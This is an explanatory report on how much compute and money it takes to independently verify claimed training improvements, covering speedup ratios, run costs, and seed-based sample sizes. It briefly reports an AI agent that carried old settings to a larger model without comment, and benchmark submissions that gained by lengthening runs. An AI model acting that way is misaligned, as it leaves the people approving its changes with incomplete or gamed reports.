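# The compute cost of independently replicating claimed training improvements

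## What a claimed training improvement is and what would confirm it

A training improvement is a change to the way developers train a machine-learning model that yields a better model for the same computation, or an equally good model for less. The change may be to the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of data), the architecture, the data, or the schedule of the run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten optimizers claimed to train language models between 1.4 and 3 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. The potential savings are large, since pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, accounted for over 95% of the training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. Even so, developers of large models have mostly stayed with AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute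 this partly to weak comparisons and small test models, which leave outsiders unsure what to believe. Some of these claims can be checked only by training again at close to the original scale, which takes about as much computation as the original work.

### The parts of a training run

A language model consists of numbers called weights, 1.2 billion of them in the largest model that Wen and colleagues trained. A training run starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch of text, the software measures how far off the predictions were, and the optimizer shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The compute of a run, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), grows with the number of weights and the number of tokens.

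Validation loss is a model's average prediction error on text held out of training, so lower is better. Most claims about training concern validation loss because it takes little compute to measure and a lower loss usually comes with better performance on practical tests. In Wen and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter runs, however, the newer optimizer Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, but its average benchmark score was no better (66.98 against 67.15).

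A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different losses, so any claimed gain should be judged against the spread among such runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that it compared recipes using one run of each, which assumed that a repeat would return the same score, and that it never tested this assumption.

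Tuning a method means searching for the settings at which it works best. Wen and colleagues searched over at least eight settings for AdamW, including the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and the batch size. Researchers compare a change against an existing method, called the baseline, which needs tuning as much as the new method does.

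A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. If the copy includes the optimizer's internal state, another team can resume the run from that point, given the same code and data. With the weights alone, the team can only measure the model as it was at that point.

### Speedup as a ratio

Researchers usually state a gain as a speedup, which is the compute the baseline needs to reach a given validation loss *L* divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same loss.

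s = C_base(L) / C_new(L)

Suppose the baseline needs 125 units of compute to reach some loss and the new method needs 100. Then s = 125/100 = 1.25. The saving is 25 units out of 125, or 20%, so "1.25 times as fast" and "20% less compute" describe the same result. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how models encode the position of words, calls this ratio the compute multiplier.

The baseline run seldom stops at exactly the loss *L*, so C_base(L) has to be estimated from a curve. Wen and colleagues trained AdamW on several amounts of data *D*, fitted a curve of the form αD^(−B) + β to the final losses, and solved for the amount of data at which AdamW would have matched the new optimizer. Their speedup is therefore a ratio of token counts. It omits the extra arithmetic that some new optimizers perform at each step, which is under 10% in a good implementation. This omission hardly matters for large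 speedups, but a method that needs 1.1 times fewer tokens and 10% more arithmetic per token saves no compute. The estimate also depends on how the curve is drawn. *LeRoPE* joins its measured points with straight segments, which exaggerate the multiplier where neighbouring points differ in compute by a factor of ten or more, so it uses the logarithm of compute to reduce the error.

A speedup also depends on the loss at which it is measured. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) compares two modified versions of Muon with the original. On a model of 210 million parameters, both versions needed 1.14 times fewer steps to reach the loss that the original had reached 20% of the way through its run. To reach the original's final loss, they needed 1.09 and 1.08 times fewer steps.

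A large speedup ratio often reflects a very small difference in loss. Loss falls slowly as compute rises, roughly as L ∝ C^(−α), and *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) cites estimates of α as low as 0.05. Since dC/C = −(1/α) dL/L, a 2% change in loss at α = 0.05 corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. With the same exponent, the speedup of 1.25 in the example above means that loss is about 1.1% lower at equal compute (1.25^(−0.05) ≈ 0.989), for example 2.967 instead of 3.000. Anything that changes either loss by 1%, such as a poor learning rate, can therefore create or erase the claimed gain.

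### Three questions under one word

People who ask for "verification" of a training improvement may want the answer to any of three questions:

1. Did the reported run take place as described?
2. Does the same recipe give the same result again?
3. Is the change better than a fair baseline at the scale where developers will use it?

Established schemes for describing replication use different terms. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the policy of ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines three. Repeatability means that researchers can redo their own computation, reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the original team's materials, and replicability means that the group gets it with materials it built entirely itself. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) instead considers whether a result holds under technically, statistically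 and conceptually identical conditions. Both schemes concern getting a result again, and neither has a separate term for whether the original run happened. That omission is reasonable among colleagues who trust one another's records, but less so between competitors. Independent replication is also the rarest kind of check. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes work by a different team with its own code as highly understudied, probably because it is so hard to do.

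Zong and Zhang (2026) come closer to what is needed here in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*. They propose a ladder of checks, from a note on relevance up to successful use in practice, and specify what each rung can support. Running the released code supports only the statement that the supplied material produces these outputs. Showing that the finding holds on independently generated evidence requires a higher rung, and showing that it is useful in deployment requires a still higher one.

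Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A change may be worthless even if the team reported its runs accurately and an outsider with the same code gets the same curves, because the team may have tuned the baseline badly. A team may also fabricate a log for a change that happens to work. Even honest measurements can differ widely, as they do in the dispute over Muon. Qiu and colleagues report that one group measured a steady twofold speedup over AdamW on models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while Wen and colleagues found a speedup of at most 1.4 times, which shrank to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues measured close to 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and they suspect that the choice of settings for the larger models explains most of the disagreement. All three groups could have reported their runs accurately, so inspecting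 any one group's records would not tell a developer which speedup to expect.

The checks address different questions. Re-executing parts of a recorded run, or examining its logs and checkpoints, tests whether the run took place. Training again with fresh seeds tests whether the recipe's result repeats. Finding out whether the change is better requires tuning the baseline properly and training both methods, and the result of a test on a smaller model applies only to that model. A rerun by a trusted third party can address all three questions if the third party is willing to run enough training.

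### Why a gain has no short certificate

Many hard problems have answers that are easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. A reader can follow a proof line by line without having had the idea for it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* discusses tasks that are far easier to verify than to solve. Programming exercises are a good example, because checking a submitted program takes seconds once somebody has written the test cases. In all these cases the solver provides a certificate, something short that lets others confirm the answer with far less effort than it took to find.

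Published weights can confirm only part of a claimed training improvement. If a team releases its final weights, anyone can measure the validation loss using a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, which establishes that a model with loss *L* exists. The weights do not show how much compute went into the model, because they carry no dependable record of how long the run lasted or how many failed attempts came before it. Nor do they establish C_base(L), the least compute with which the baseline, at its best settings, would have reached the same loss, because that concerns a different run. If a baseline run reaches that loss with 125 units of compute, then 125 units are enough, but better settings might have needed only 110.

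So the gain has to be measured by training models, because theory cannot yet predict an untried method's final loss to within one per cent, the precision needed to establish a speedup of 1.25. Training one large model with the new method is not enough either. The developers of Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon, and Qiu and colleagues take Muon's success on trillion-parameter models as a sign that it could replace AdamW. Such a model shows that Muon works at that size, but measuring the speedup would require a comparable model trained with AdamW. Wen and colleagues, extrapolating from 16 smaller runs, predict that at 7 billion parameters and a standard amount of data Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. Their prediction depends on the curve they fitted, and training a 7-billion-parameter model with each optimizer would test it directly.

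A gain is still well defined. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* separates tasks that are expensive to verify from those that are hard to verify for other reasons. Training improvements are mostly the expensive kind. Two researchers who disagree about an optimizer can usually agree on the experiment that would settle it, though they may not be able to pay for it.

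### Cheap claims and expensive ones

Some training improvements can be checked without a training run. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. If a new kernel returns exactly the same numbers as the old one but faster, the training run will pass through the same weights and end at the same loss. A checker only needs to compare the outputs on a good range of inputs and time both versions, which takes an afternoon. But a kernel that rounds differently, or works at lower precision to save time, may alter the course of training, so the claim that it does no harm concerns the whole run.

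Claims about short runs take little compute to replicate because each run is brief. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an AI agent search for better ways to train a small language model. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. That is about one experiment every four minutes, and anyone with similar hardware could repeat any of them just as quickly.

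A short run can miss effects that appear late in training. Most runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues found that during this phase the loss curves of different optimizers can cross, sometimes more than once. Some settings also bring the loss down quickly at first and then stall. A checker who stops a fifth of the way through to save money may therefore pick the wrong winner, and Wen and colleagues advise comparing only final checkpoints. Even the final ranking can depend on the planned length of the run. They measured length against the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Muon was the best of the optimizers they tested at up to four times that amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times.

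Effects that appear only in large models take the most compute to confirm. Suppose, for illustration, that a change gives a speedup of 1.02 on a small model and that the speedup grows in proportion to C^0.05, where C is training compute. At a thousand times the compute, the speedup would be 1.02 × 1000^0.05, or about 1.44, which is a very valuable gain. On the small model, the same change would lower the loss by about a tenth of one per cent, which a checker could easily mistake for chance. Real cases may resemble this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that at small scale a handful of changes account for most of the measured gains, while many contribute little. It then tests whether the largest historical gains came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, such as the move to the Chinchilla rule from an earlier rule for dividing compute between model size and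 data. If that pattern is general, the most valuable improvements are also the hardest to check with little compute.

Recent work on pre-pretraining, which briefly trains a model on artificial symbol sequences before any ordinary text, illustrates the difficulty. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compared several versions at three compute budgets, the largest nine times the smallest, with three seeds each, and found none that scaled better than the baseline. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested models of up to 3 billion parameters and reports a benefit at that size, but because of the compute required, it used single runs for most configurations and repeated only the most important one with extra seeds. The second study reached a larger scale with less repetition, and the two measure success partly in different ways. Neither gives a firm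 answer to a developer deciding whether to adopt the method for a much larger model.

### Who needs the answer

A laboratory that adopts a rival's published method for its next large model risks the whole run if the method fails, and one that ignores a real gain overspends on every later run. Conference reviewers have to judge such claims without a compute budget. People asked to approve changes designed by AI systems are in a harder position than either, because their approval is supposed to be a safeguard. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and then issued a statement. Its signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*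 (2024) rules out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement is a proposal with no legal force, and it does not specify what an approver should know before agreeing. But an approver who has no way to check what a training change does must rely on the system's own report.

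Some evidence suggests that this report may need checking. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent tuned a small image classifier, and several of its findings reversed when it moved to a larger one with a harder task. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had hurt the small model by 0.68 percentage points but helped the large one by 0.77. The agent carried its old settings over without comment and retested them only when a human prompted it. Model size alone may not explain the reversal, since the task changed too, but an approver who relied on the earlier findings would have been wrong either way.

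AI systems also increase the number of claims that need checking. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that AI has greatly reduced the effort of producing plausible research without a comparable fall in the effort of checking it, and that every reader who wants to verify a result has to repeat that work. Ma's main concern is the labour of reconstructing an argument from prose, and the proposed remedy is a structured map of claims and evidence to accompany each paper. Such a map would help a reviewer find the run that supports a claim, but it wouldn't reduce the compute needed to repeat that run. Karpathy, for example, applied all 20 of the agent's changes together to a somewhat larger model and saw training speed up by 11%, but this doesn't show which of the 20 still helped at the new size. Testing them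 directly by ablation, which means removing one change at a time and training again, would take 20 more runs of the larger model, plus repeats to rule out chance.

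## What a full independent rerun costs, compared with producing the claim

A full rerun means independently retraining both the baseline and the changed method at the scale for which the improvement is claimed. The total compute depends first on how much one training run uses, which anyone can estimate from the size of the model and the amount of training text.

### The arithmetic in one run

The compute C of a run, in FLOP, is about six times the number of weights N times the number of training tokens D:

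C ≈ 6 × N × D

To predict the next token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per weight per token. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as much computation, another 4 FLOP, because the software has to pass the error back through every layer and also compute each weight's share of it. The total is 6 FLOP per weight per token. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating distant tokens, which grows with the length of the passage. In models that activate only some of their weights for each token, N, the weight count, includes only the active ones. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues used this estimate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper behind the Chinchilla rule.

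The largest model that Wen and colleagues trained has 1.2 billion weights. Training a model of that size on 192 billion tokens of text takes 6 × (1.2 × 10^9) × (1.92 × 10^11), or about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. This amount of text is 160 tokens per weight, eight times the Chinchilla amount.

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP represents the upper end of the range and takes about 360,000 times as much compute as the small run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) implies that the leading models of 2025 took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so this run corresponds to a somewhat later and larger model.

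### From arithmetic to dollars

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Real runs achieve much less because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour, and rents for $3 an hour.

The small run then takes 960 chip-hours and costs about $2,900. A rented machine with eight H100s would finish it in five days. The large run takes about 350 million chip-hours and costs about $1 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 145 days. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* puts the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at $100 million.

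The cost of each run depends directly on both assumptions. If the chips performed only 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, each run would cost a third more. Rental prices vary by more than a third. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 on an index of transactions and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. The cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 at the start of October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

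| Price per H100-hour | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP (960 chip-hours) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (347 million chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.35, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2,260 | $0.82 billion |
| $2.74, transactions, October 2026 | $2,630 | $0.95 billion |
| $3.00, working assumption | $2,880 | $1.04 billion |
| $3.53, median advertised, October 2026 | $3,390 | $1.23 billion |
| $4.50, Nebius on demand, October 2026 | $4,320 | $1.56 billion |

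So $3 is a reasonable middle figure, and the highest price in the table is less than twice the lowest. Part of the spread comes from differences in what customers rent. S&P Global Energy, which publishes daily chip rental prices, notes that prices vary by provider, type of service and contract, which makes comparable capacity hard to price. Newer chips don't necessarily save money. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. That is 2.6 times the H100's transaction price, so the B300 lowers the bill only if it does more than 2.6 times as much useful work in the same time.

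### Paying for both sides of the comparison

A speedup is a ratio between two runs, so a checker has to train twice. If the claimant's run with the new method took compute C, and the claimed speedup is s, the baseline should need s × C to reach the same loss. With n runs of each method, the whole check costs

n(1 + s)C + T

where T is the compute spent on finding good settings for the baseline and, if necessary, for the new method. How large n and T have to be are questions of their own, and the simplest case sets n = 1 and T = 0.

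For a claimed speedup of 1.25, that simplest case costs 2.25 times as much as the claimant's run. Checking the small example then costs about $6,500, and checking the large one costs about $2.3 billion. Three runs of each method would raise the totals to about $19,400 and $7 billion.

The checker plans the baseline run to use exactly 1.25 times as much compute as the new method's run, with the learning rate falling to its final value at the end. The true speedup is smaller than claimed if the baseline finishes with a lower loss than the new method, and larger if it finishes with a higher loss. Extending a finished baseline run would not be a fair substitute, because its learning rate has already fallen.

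A replication can use less compute by giving both methods the same budget and comparing their final losses, for a total of 2nC. This shows which method is better at that budget, but not how much compute it saves. Converting the difference in loss into a speedup requires more baseline runs of different lengths, like those of Wen and colleagues. For claims of modest speedups, this design saves little anyway, since 2 runs' worth of compute is only 11% less than 2.25.

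The claimant may have paid for only one of these runs. A laboratory that trains a new model with a new optimizer usually has records of its previous model, trained the old way, and can use that run as the baseline. It would have trained the previous model anyway, so the baseline adds nothing to the cost of the claim. Even the run with the new optimizer may not count as an expense of the claim, because it produces a model that the laboratory can sell. An outside checker has to pay for both runs and has no other use for the models. Measured by extra spending, the check can therefore cost far more than 2.25 times what the claim did.

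An old production run is often a poor baseline because the data and code have usually changed since. A checker who trains both methods on the same data with the same code uses more compute than a claimant who reused an old run, but part of that extra compute goes toward a better comparison.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

So far the claimant's only cost has been the final run, but most improvements come out of a search. Suppose the claimant spent E on experiments that led to the new method and then made m runs at full scale. The ratio of checking to producing is

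R = [n(1 + s)C + T] / (E + mC)

Consider a claimed speedup of 1.25, where the claimant did one full-scale run and the check runs each method once without tuning. The check uses as much compute as the original work (R = 1) when E is 1.25C, and less than the original work if the search was longer. If the search used a hundred times the compute of the final run, the check uses about 2% as much compute as the original work. With three runs per method, the search has to exceed 5.75C before the check uses less compute than the original work.

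Karpathy's agent, which ran 700 short experiments, is a clear example of a long search. Checking whether the final recipe beats the starting one at that size takes two runs of the same length, or under 0.3% of the number the agent made. Repeating those runs would raise that share, but the check would still use far less compute than the search.

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) is based on a much larger search. It studies parameterizations, which are rules for how starting weights and learning rates should change as a model grows wider. The team trained tens of thousands of models, combining three optimizers, four parameterizations and more than a dozen learning rates at fourteen model sizes, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. Soon after the paper appeared, an engineer estimated that repeating all this would cost about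 $13 million. The estimate needed many approximations, so only its order of magnitude deserves much trust. At $3 per chip-hour and the speed assumed above, $13 million pays for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Few people would need to repeat all of it. One of the paper's findings is that a new rule for setting each layer's learning rate, used with the standard parameterization, outperforms a well-known alternative called muP. A developer who cares about that result at one size could train two models to check it. With 26.8 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of text, each run would take about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP and cost about $180,000, so the pair would cost less than 3% of $13 million. But this would test only one comparison at one size. The paper's broader finding, that good settings can carry over from small models to large ones under all four parameterizations, is a pattern across many runs,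 so confirming it would also take many runs. Checking a result is therefore cheap only if the search was needed to find the result and isn't part of the result itself.

### When checking is dearer than producing

Testing a training idea may take days, even if writing it down takes minutes. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this imbalance into a test of whether AI agents can improve training algorithms. It uses ten research projects, each with working code and a starting model. One fine-tunes a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, for example, and another trains a 3-billion-parameter model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. An agent has four hours on one B300 to read the code, rewrite it and try out ideas against a quick stand-in for the final evaluation. It submits only the code, without any weights it has trained. The researchers then run that code from scratch until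 it finishes or twelve hours have passed, and score the resulting model with an evaluation that the agent could not use. They put each project's original code through the same procedure as a baseline.

Retraining can therefore take three times as much chip time as producing the idea, or six times as much including the baseline run. Chi and colleagues also spent $5,334 on model access for the agents' 290 attempts (29 configurations of AI systems on ten tasks), or about $18 per attempt, not counting chip time. At the November 2026 price of $7.19 an hour, the four hours of chip time add $29, so an average attempt costs about $47. Twelve hours of retraining cost $86, and a baseline run of the same length costs another $86. Checking one isolated claim would therefore cost up to $173, or 3.7 times as much as producing it.

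Chi and colleagues paid less than that per claim because all 29 attempts at each task shared one baseline run. The baseline's share falls to about $3 per attempt, which brings the check down to $89, or 1.9 times the cost of producing the claim. If k claims share a baseline, the formula for the cost per claim becomes n(1 + s/k)C plus tuning, so the baseline adds almost nothing when k is large. This works only when the claims concern the same baseline, data and scale, which is easy to arrange in a benchmark but uncommon among published papers.

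The ratio also depends on how much the agent costs to run. The most expensive configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, cost $626 for ten tasks. With chip time included, one attempt cost about $91, slightly more than the $89 for checking it. With the cheapest configuration, which cost $4 for ten tasks, chip time was nearly all the cost of producing the idea.

These figures are upper limits on chip time, not measurements. Some runs may finish before twelve hours, and two of the ten tasks involve no training in their original form: one averages the weights of 72 existing models, and the other removes weights from a finished model. Chi and colleagues also included only projects whose results they could recompute in half a day on a single chip, which excluded the claims that take the most compute to check. Because runs may stop early, equal time limits do not guarantee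 equal compute, and a submission can beat a baseline that finishes early just by training for longer. Of the submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 96% changed how long the run lasts or how often it saves.

The retraining was still worthwhile. In 124 of the 290 attempts (43%), the agent ended with a result worse than the original code's or with no usable model. The agents could test their ideas for four hours and still failed this often, which is a reason not to accept such improvements based on quick tests alone.

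At larger scales, the imbalance can grow without limit, depending on what the claimant has done. If the claimant measured the gain with a full-scale run, a single check costs at most 1 + s times as much as that run, plus tuning. If an agent proposes a change after $47 worth of small experiments and predicts that it will help a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, testing the prediction directly costs about $2.3 billion, but the checker would then be paying for the first measurement of the predicted gain.

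### What adopted innovations took to develop

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. To gauge how much compute each innovation's developers had used, he estimated the compute of every model trained in the original paper and added up the results.

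Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of arithmetic. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematical operations, such as methods for dividing a model among many chips. Their developers could test them without a full training run, as with an exact kernel. The other 27 range from 2 × 10^18 to 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of 2.76 × 10^21. At the assumed speed and price, some of them convert as follows.

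| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Cost at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, the standard optimizer | 1.76 × 10^19 | $37 |
| Transformer, the architecture of most language models | 4.00 × 10^19 | $83 |
| RMSNorm, a way of keeping values in a steady range | 1.37 × 10^20 | $285 |
| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing, which spreads work among parts of a model | 2.76 × 10^21 | $5,750 |
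| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10^23 | $219,000 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | $802,000 |

Repeating every experiment in the median paper would therefore cost about as much as two of the small runs above. The dollar figures are what it would cost to rent the same amount of compute today, not what the developers paid. The Transformer's developers, for example, used slower chips in 2017.

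Barnett notes that his totals leave out failed experiments and early explorations, which may have used a great deal of compute. E is therefore larger than the papers show, and repeating only the published experiments takes less compute than the original work, by an unknown amount. Barnett does not treat his totals as the minimum compute needed, because researchers with less might have used it more carefully. The catalogue also includes only innovations that developers went on to use, whereas a checker also has to test unsuccessful claims, each of which takes as much compute to test as a successful one.

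The low figures apply to the scale of the original papers. Barnett warns that validating an innovation at scale may often take much more compute than its first paper used, and that only some of the papers include such a test. A comparison at 5 × 10^26 FLOP with a speedup of 1.25 would take about 400,000 times the compute of the median paper, and about 2,900 times that of the paper that used the most. Introducing AdamW took very little compute, and developers became confident in it through years of use in larger models, so no one had to spend compute on a separate check.

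Barnett finds that the compute per innovation, excluding innovations that took negligible compute, has risen 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys has risen only about 1.3-fold. The dollar cost per innovation has therefore roughly doubled each year. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP, or about $2 million at the assumed rates.

### A fixed result gets cheaper while the frontier moves

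Reproducing a training result can cost very little once it is a few years old. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour, for about $43,000. In 2024, Karpathy reproduced it in 24 hours for $672, as Tom's Hardware reported. By January 2026, he could exceed GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Willison (2026), quoting Karpathy's calculation, puts the reduction from OpenAI's cost at 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT*, a software vendor's guide, reports a time of 1.65 hours, so the cost has probably fallen further since January 2026.

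The cost of checking a claim falls less than that history suggests. Renting the hardware cost $256 an hour in 2019 and $24 an hour in 2026, about 11 times less. The remaining factor of 55 comes from shorter training time, due to faster chips and better code, data and training methods. Karpathy wanted to match a score, so he could use every improvement found since 2019. Someone checking a claimed gain also benefits from cheaper arithmetic, but has to train the baseline as it was, without the later improvements, or they will be making a different comparison.

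If the price of reaching a given score kept falling as it did for GPT-2, matching the result of today's $1 billion run would cost about $1.8 million in seven years. Repeating the original run operation for operation would still cost about $170 million, if the amount of computation a dollar buys kept growing 1.3-fold a year. Even that slower improvement isn't guaranteed every year. H100 rents rose by 35% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so a checker who waited through those months for a cheaper rerun on the same chips would have paid more.

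Waiting also makes the answer less useful. A laboratory choosing an optimizer for its next model needs to know now, and in seven years both methods may be obsolete. The largest runs will also have grown by then, so the check that has become affordable will only settle the question for models that are small by current standards at that time.

### Costs that the compute figure omits

An estimate in chip-hours assumes that the checker has everything else the claimant had. Often the checker lacks the training data, because many companies do not release it. A checker can use a public dataset instead, but if the gain then fails to appear, the cause may be either the method or the different data. Separating the two would take further runs on other data, each using as many chip-hours as the first.

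Missing code causes a similar problem, because a checker who rebuilds a method from its written description may introduce an error that hides a real gain. An agent in Chi and colleagues' benchmark had this problem while removing weights from a trained model. Its first attempt scored a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 572, against 53.4 for the original code. The agent traced the failure to a step that overwrote the data meant for the model's first layer, and its submission eventually reached about 13. Someone who stopped after the first attempt would have rejected a method that greatly improved on the baseline. Finding such errors takes skilled labour and extra runs, which n(1 + s)C does not include.

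A rerun also needs all its chips at the same time. Some innovations that Barnett lists as needing negligible arithmetic still required a lot of hardware. The test of PTD-P, a method for dividing training among many chips, used equipment equal to about 480 H100s. It needed them only briefly, but a checker with a single machine could not repeat the test at that scale. For the large run, a checker with 1,000 H100s would take about 40 years to train one model and about 89 years to complete both sides of the comparison. Renting more chips is not always possible. SemiAnalysis described on-demand capacity as sold out across all chip types in early 2026.

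Claimants also often pay less for compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* notes that a technology company's internal cost for compute can differ greatly from what a customer pays for the same amount. A company that designs its own chips may pay less per hour, although it has already paid to develop them. If an outsider pays twice as much per chip-hour as the claimant, a check that takes 2.25 times the claimant's compute costs 4.5 times as much. Only organisations with very large clusters of their own could avoid this higher price, and for a claim at the frontier, most of them are the claimant's direct competitors.

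## How many runs it takes to tell a gain from chance

In the formula n(1 + s)C + T, n is the number of times the checker trains each method. The check uses the least compute when n = 1, but with one run of each method, the losses will differ somewhat even if the change does nothing. The number of runs needed depends on how much the loss varies between runs and how small a gain is worth detecting.

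### Why two runs of one recipe end differently

Most of the variation between runs comes from the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. No seed's result is more correct than another's, so a developer wants to know a recipe's average loss over many seeds. One run gives only a rough estimate of that average.

Runs with the same seed can differ too, because chips round the result of every addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000 because the format can't hold that many digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A training chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run depending on which part of the chip finishes first. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow because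 each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Developers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training somewhat. For one small language model, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that this variation between runs with the same seed is much smaller than the variation between seeds.

### The sample-size formula

Let σ be the standard deviation of the final loss across seeds, or the spread for short, and let δ be the smallest improvement in loss that the checker wants to detect. The checker can make two mistakes. One is to accept a change that does nothing, and the significance level is the chance of this. The other is to miss a real gain, and the power of the test is the chance of avoiding that. The number of runs needed for each method is

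n = 2(σ/δ)²(z_α + z_β)²

where z_α and z_β are distances on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. At 1% significance z_α is 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity lands that far above its average 1% of the time. At 80% power z_β is 0.84.

If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has one of σ√(2/n). To keep false alarms at 1%, the checker accepts the change only if the measured difference exceeds 2.33σ√(2/n). A real gain δ must be 0.84σ√(2/n) above that threshold to pass 80% of the time, so δ = 3.17σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives about 20(σ/δ)².

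A gain as large as the spread takes about 20 runs per method to detect, and a gain three times as large takes 3 (2.2 rounded up). Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so a gain of half the spread takes about 80.

These numbers apply when the checker already knows the spread. A checker who has to estimate it from the same few runs needs a stricter test, because three runs can happen to fall much closer together than runs usually do. With three runs per method, the chance of detecting a gain of three spreads then drops from over 80% to a little over half. A fourth run per method brings it back to about 80%.

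### Using the same seeds for both methods

A checker can often save runs by training both methods on the same set of seeds and comparing them pair by pair. If a certain order of the data happens to suit the model, both methods benefit and the advantage cancels out of the difference. Let ρ be the correlation between the two methods' losses across seeds, which is 0 if a good seed for one tells nothing about the other and 1 if the losses rise and fall together exactly. The formula becomes

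n = 2(1 − ρ)(σ/δ)²(z_α + z_β)²

Detecting a gain as large as the spread between runs takes 20 runs per method if the runs are unpaired. Pairing them reduces this to 10 if the correlation between paired runs, ρ, is 0.5, and to 2 if ρ is 0.9. However, the checker would need more than 2 pairs to find out that ρ is 0.9.

The saving from shared seeds depends on the kind of change. Two optimizers can start from identical weights and read identical batches, so their losses may be strongly correlated. A new architecture often has weights of a different shape, which rules out identical starting points, and a change to the data removes the shared batch order. Low hardware noise is encouraging because it means the seed's influence persists through small disturbances during training. The checker still has to measure whether that influence also persists when the optimizer changes, and this takes more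 than one shared seed, since one method may do unusually well on a particular seed.

### The nanoGPT speedrun and its eight-run rule

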